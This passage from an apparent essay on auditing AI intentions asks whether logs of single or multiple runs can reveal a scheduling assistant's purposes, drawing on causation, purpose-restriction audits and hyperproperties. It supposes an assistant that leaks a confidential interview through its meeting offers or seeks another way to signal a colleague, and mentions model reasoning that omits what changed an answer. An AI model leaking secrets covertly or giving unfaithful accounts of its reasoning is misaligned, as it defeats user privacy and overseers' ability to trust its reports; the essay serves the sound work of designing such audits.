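This preserves the premise but supports the conclusion less than one might expect. An engineer can establish once, by studying or testing the program, that it acts on the plans it stores. After that, a reviewer can find the plan in the log of any single run.

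Having a plan also differs from acting on it, as an example by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows. Louis plans to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis planned to kill his uncle and did kill him, but he did not run him over to carry out the plan. A user who wants to restrict an assistant's intentions therefore has to choose between banning a plan and banning actions done because of it. To enforce the second ban, a reviewer must know that the plan produced the action.

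### Backup causes

The first premise is harder to defend when the same action would have happened anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones does not, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Jones poisons Smith for reasons of his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones would still have killed Smith without those reasons, but they are why he did it.

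The scheduling assistant could have a backup too. Suppose it proposes 11 after a confidential interview and 10 after an ordinary meeting, but a second component changes every proposal of 10 to 11 before it goes out. Colleagues then receive an offer of 11 whatever the reason for the 9 o'clock entry. The system satisfies rule R in this situation and reveals nothing. But in run B the assistant proposed 11 because of the interview, and the second component did nothing.

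Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of causation handles such cases by holding the backup's actual behavior fixed. In run B the second component stayed idle. If the entry had been ordinary and the component had still stayed idle, the offer would have been 10, so the interview did affect the offer. Coenen and colleagues' contingencies do the same for traces.

If the log records the assistant's proposals as well as the final offers, a reviewer can find this dependence by comparing two ordinary runs, one with a proposal of 11 and one with a proposal of 10. This doesn't work for Jones, because Black's intervention would have changed Jones's own decision. The reviewer would need a run in which Jones lacks his reasons and Black still does nothing, which can't occur if Black is reliable. The first premise is therefore defensible only if the "other circumstances" include some that the system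 never reaches. Even a reviewer with every run the system can produce may still lack the run needed for this comparison.

The two definitions of intention give different results when Jones is certain that Black will succeed. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that it believes will happen whatever it does, so Jones does not intentionally cause the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he still intends to kill Smith but bears no blame for the death. In the usual version, Jones does not know about Black, so the death is intended under both definitions.

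### Ruling out a purpose from one log

A different objection to the second premise is that a reviewer who understands the task and assumes the agent is good at it may know a lot about what the agent would do. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) build an audit method on this idea in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*. They argue that an action is for a purpose exactly when it is part of a plan that serves the purpose as well as possible.

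A model of the task lists its possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward that measures how well each action serves the purpose. An agent that plans for the purpose picks a strategy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. It also leaves out actions that contribute nothing. An auditor can work out which behaviour such strategies allow. If a log fits none of these strategies, the agent was not acting only for that purpose.

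In their example, a hospital physician sends a patient's record to a private practice that he owns and says it was for diagnosis. The practice can only analyse X-rays. If the log shows that he sent the record before taking the X-ray, the transfer can't have been for diagnosis, and the auditor can tell this without looking at another patient's case. The same holds if the X-ray had already made the diagnosis clear and a second opinion would add nothing. A survey by Tschantz and colleagues found that people's use of the word "purpose" fits this account much better than one in which an action is for a purpose whenever it helps achieve that purpose.

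*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a later paper by the same researchers, gives a numerical example. A website must choose one of three advertisements and has promised not to use the visitor's gender for marketing. The first advertisement is worth 9 for a woman and 3 for a man, the second is worth 7 for either, and the third is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man. Half of all visitors are women. Without using gender, the expected value is 6 for the first or third advertisement and 7 for the second, so the website should always show the second. A single log showing the first advertisement is therefore inconsistent with good marketing that ignores gender.

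These examples show that one trace can rule out a purpose, but only if the auditor also has a model of the task and assumes that the agent is competent. The auditor can then work out what the agent would have done if it had been pursuing the purpose. The examples do not refute the second premise, because the single-trace argument applies only to a reviewer without such knowledge. If the assumption of competence is wrong, the audit can raise a false alarm. For example, if an advertiser pays the website to show everyone the first advertisement, the log looks like a breach even though the website makes no use of gender.

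Logs are also much better at excluding purposes than at confirming them. If the private practice offers the best test for the patient, the referral is part of a good plan for diagnosis, but it may equally be part of a good plan for profit. The consequences depend on the type of rule:

- **"Use records only for treatment."** One log can prove a breach, if it fits no good plan for treatment.
- **"Do not use messages for marketing."** One log can clear the agent, if it fits no good plan for marketing. A log that does fit one proves nothing, because the agent may have had another purpose.

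Whether one run is enough to judge the scheduling assistant's intention depends on what the task rewards. If the purpose is to meet as early as possible, offering 11 when 10 is free shows that the assistant is not pursuing it. But if both hours serve the purpose equally well, we can't tell from run B whether the assistant is pursuing it.

### Measuring intention from a policy

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also start from one trace. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and investigators want to know whether it was acting towards a collision. For each state on the way to the accident, they compute the probability of a collision under the car's own policy, P, and under the most and least dangerous policies that count as reasonable, P_max and P_min. The intention quotient is

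ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

If the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, then ρ = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The denominator, 0.8, is the scope of agency, which measures how much the car could influence the event. The method averages the quotient over the trace, giving more weight to states where the car had more influence. If the average quotient and the scope are both high enough, the researchers treat this as evidence of intentional behaviour.

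When one trace gives no clear result, they add similar scenarios, such as one where the pedestrian is visible earlier. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also describes examining the recorded trace first and turning to counterfactual traces only if the evidence is insufficient.

To detect intention, this method uses the car's complete policy and a model of its surroundings in addition to the trace of a single execution. The probability P covers everything the car might do from that state on. Investigators use the trace only to choose which states to examine.

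The quotient also covers more than intention as Ward and colleagues define it, because a high quotient does not distinguish aims from side effects. If the garage fire was certain to destroy Alice's car, which would otherwise have been safe, Bob's quotient for destroying it is 1, the maximum, but under their definition he did not intend to destroy it.

Knowledge of similar agents can partly replace knowledge of the agent itself. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes two agents, one trained to collect green reward pills and the other to collect red ones. After watching an agent of unknown type, the researchers could estimate its type and, from that, what it would have done in a different setting. They caution that such claims about a particular agent are not meaningful without a suitable population for comparison.

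### Putting the program in the trace

The third premise is true by definition, but it does not specify what a trace contains. Clarkson and Schneider point out that sufficiently rich states can encode other ways of describing a system, including its branching structure and probabilities. Every state could even include the agent's entire program.

Any hyperproperty H then becomes a trace property P, provided that the program determines which traces a system can produce. P is the set of enriched traces whose program produces a system that satisfies H.

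1. If a program's system satisfies H, all its enriched traces contain that program, so they all lie in P.
2. If the system does not satisfy H, none of its enriched traces lies in P.
3. So the system satisfies H exactly when all its enriched traces lie in P.

A breach is visible at the first step, before the assistant has done anything, because the first state already contains the program. The single-trace argument relied on a system whose only trace is t. It fails here because a trace that includes a program can come only from a system that runs that program.

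The result shows that whether a requirement is relational depends on what the traces record. Rule R is relational if they record only calendars and offers, but it is a trace property if they also record the program. The result does not make relational requirements easier to check, because the reviewer still has to work out all the other executions from the enriched log and compare them. With a language model, that log would contain billions of numbers, and nobody could tell their combined effect by reading them.

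A log could instead record the internal steps of one run without the whole program. It might show, for example, that the assistant read the confidential entry and took a branch that depends on it, which is good evidence that the entry played a role. But the entry made no difference if the other branch would have led to the same offer, and the log does not show what that branch would have done.

The internal activity of a language model is harder to interpret. Researchers can apply a probe to a single run, for example to detect whether the prompt is a test. But they train the probe on many test and non-test prompts, so interpreting one trace this way relies on earlier comparisons. The model's written reasoning is easier to read, but in the experiments with hints, it often omitted something that changed the answer.

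### A planner and a lookup table

Conversely, even the full set of executions may not determine an agent's intentions. Suppose one version of the considerate assistant is a planner. For each free hour, it predicts how rested the user will be and how soon the team can meet, then offers the hour with the best result. A programmer runs this planner on every possible calendar for a ten-slot day and stores the answers in a table. Each slot is free, ordinary or confidential, so the table has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows. A second assistant only looks up the calendar in this table and sends the stored offer.

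If traces record only calendars and offers, the two assistants have the same traces. A hyperproperty must therefore accept both or neither, as with the two coin-tossing assistants. Many people would say the planner acts to give the user a rest and the table acts for no reason. If they are right, this difference in intention is not a hyperproperty of behaviour, and we cannot detect it from any number of logs.

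Tschantz and colleagues draw a related distinction in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*. Under their "cognitive" definition, the website keeps its promise only if it chooses advertisements by planning without using the visitor's gender. Under their "behaviorist" definition, its behaviour only has to be consistent with such planning, however it makes its choices. They use the behaviorist definition for audits, because an auditor cannot examine how an agent thinks and may care only about the consequences.

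Tschantz and colleagues prove that an agent that meets the cognitive definition also meets a form of noninterference. An agent that meets only the behaviorist definition may not. Suppose 10 and 11 o'clock suit a task equally well, and the assistant uses the confidential interview to break the tie. Either offer is part of a good plan, but the choice between them reveals the interview. They argue that such interference cannot further the restricted purpose, and they consider this protection enough for that purpose. A user who wants the interview to stay secret needs stronger protection.

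The tie-break also shows that offers can depend on the hidden reason without anyone intending it. Pandey and colleagues note that when their auditor finds such a dependence, the cause could be a harmless tie-break, a deliberate choice or an injected instruction. They treat purpose as a limit on information. They regard this account and the planning account as complementary, and describe reconciling the two as an open problem.

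A behaviourist can accept that the lookup table has the same intentions as the planner. Ward and colleagues define intention behaviourally, so they can ascribe it to any system that adapts when outcomes change, though they consider the ascription more appropriate the better the system fits the model of a rational agent.

Someone who finds this absurd can consider a wider range of circumstances. If the user adds an eleventh slot or notes that an interview will be short, the planner adjusts its offers, but the table has no matching row. The two trace sets then differ, so comparing behaviour can distinguish the assistants. But a programmer could extend the table to cover the new cases, so for any finite range of circumstances, some table matches the planner.

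The remaining option is to record in the traces how the assistant arrives at each offer, which shows whether it searched through options or did a single lookup.

The best response depends on why the user cares about the assistant's intentions. If the assistant will only ever see calendars that are in the table, neither the user nor a colleague could notice any change when the table replaces the planner. If the assistant may face new circumstances, the difference matters a great deal, as it did for the CoinRun agents, which behaved alike until someone moved the coin.

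### Which constraints on intention are relational

The argument does not hold for every constraint on an agent's reasons, because its conclusion depends on what the traces record and what the reviewer knows. The table sorts possible constraints on the scheduling assistant. The rows that mention the colleague or the rest use the behavioural definition of intention, and assume that one can change whether an outcome will happen anyway without changing anything else that matters to the assistant.

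| Constraint | What the traces record | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the task. | actions | trace property |
| In every run, act as a competent planner for this purpose could. | actions, with a known model of the task | trace property |
| Never choose an hour in order to inform a colleague. | calendars, offers and what the colleague already knows | relational; two logs can prove a breach by a deterministic assistant |
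| At least sometimes, choose an hour in order to give the user a rest. | calendars, offers and whether a rest is certain anyway | relational; two logs can confirm it for a deterministic assistant, but no finite number can refute it |
| Never store a plan to inform a colleague. | the assistant's stored plans | trace property |
| Choose by planning, not from a table. | calendars and offers | not a hyperproperty |
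| Any requirement on the assistant's possible behaviour | the whole program, in every state | trace property |

Ward and colleagues treat an agent's random choice as a private input. If the log records this input and the auditor can reuse it, two runs are enough to prove a breach even if the assistant chooses randomly. Otherwise, the auditor needs a statistical test.

A user who wants to keep interviews secret should not rely on a rule about intentions, because the considerate assistant reveals the interviews without meaning to. Rule R addresses secrecy directly, as does requiring equal distributions for a random assistant. A rule about intentions is useful when the user expects the assistant to face untested situations. For example, a signalling assistant that can no longer choose the hours might look for another way to tell the colleague, while the considerate assistant would have no reason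 to.
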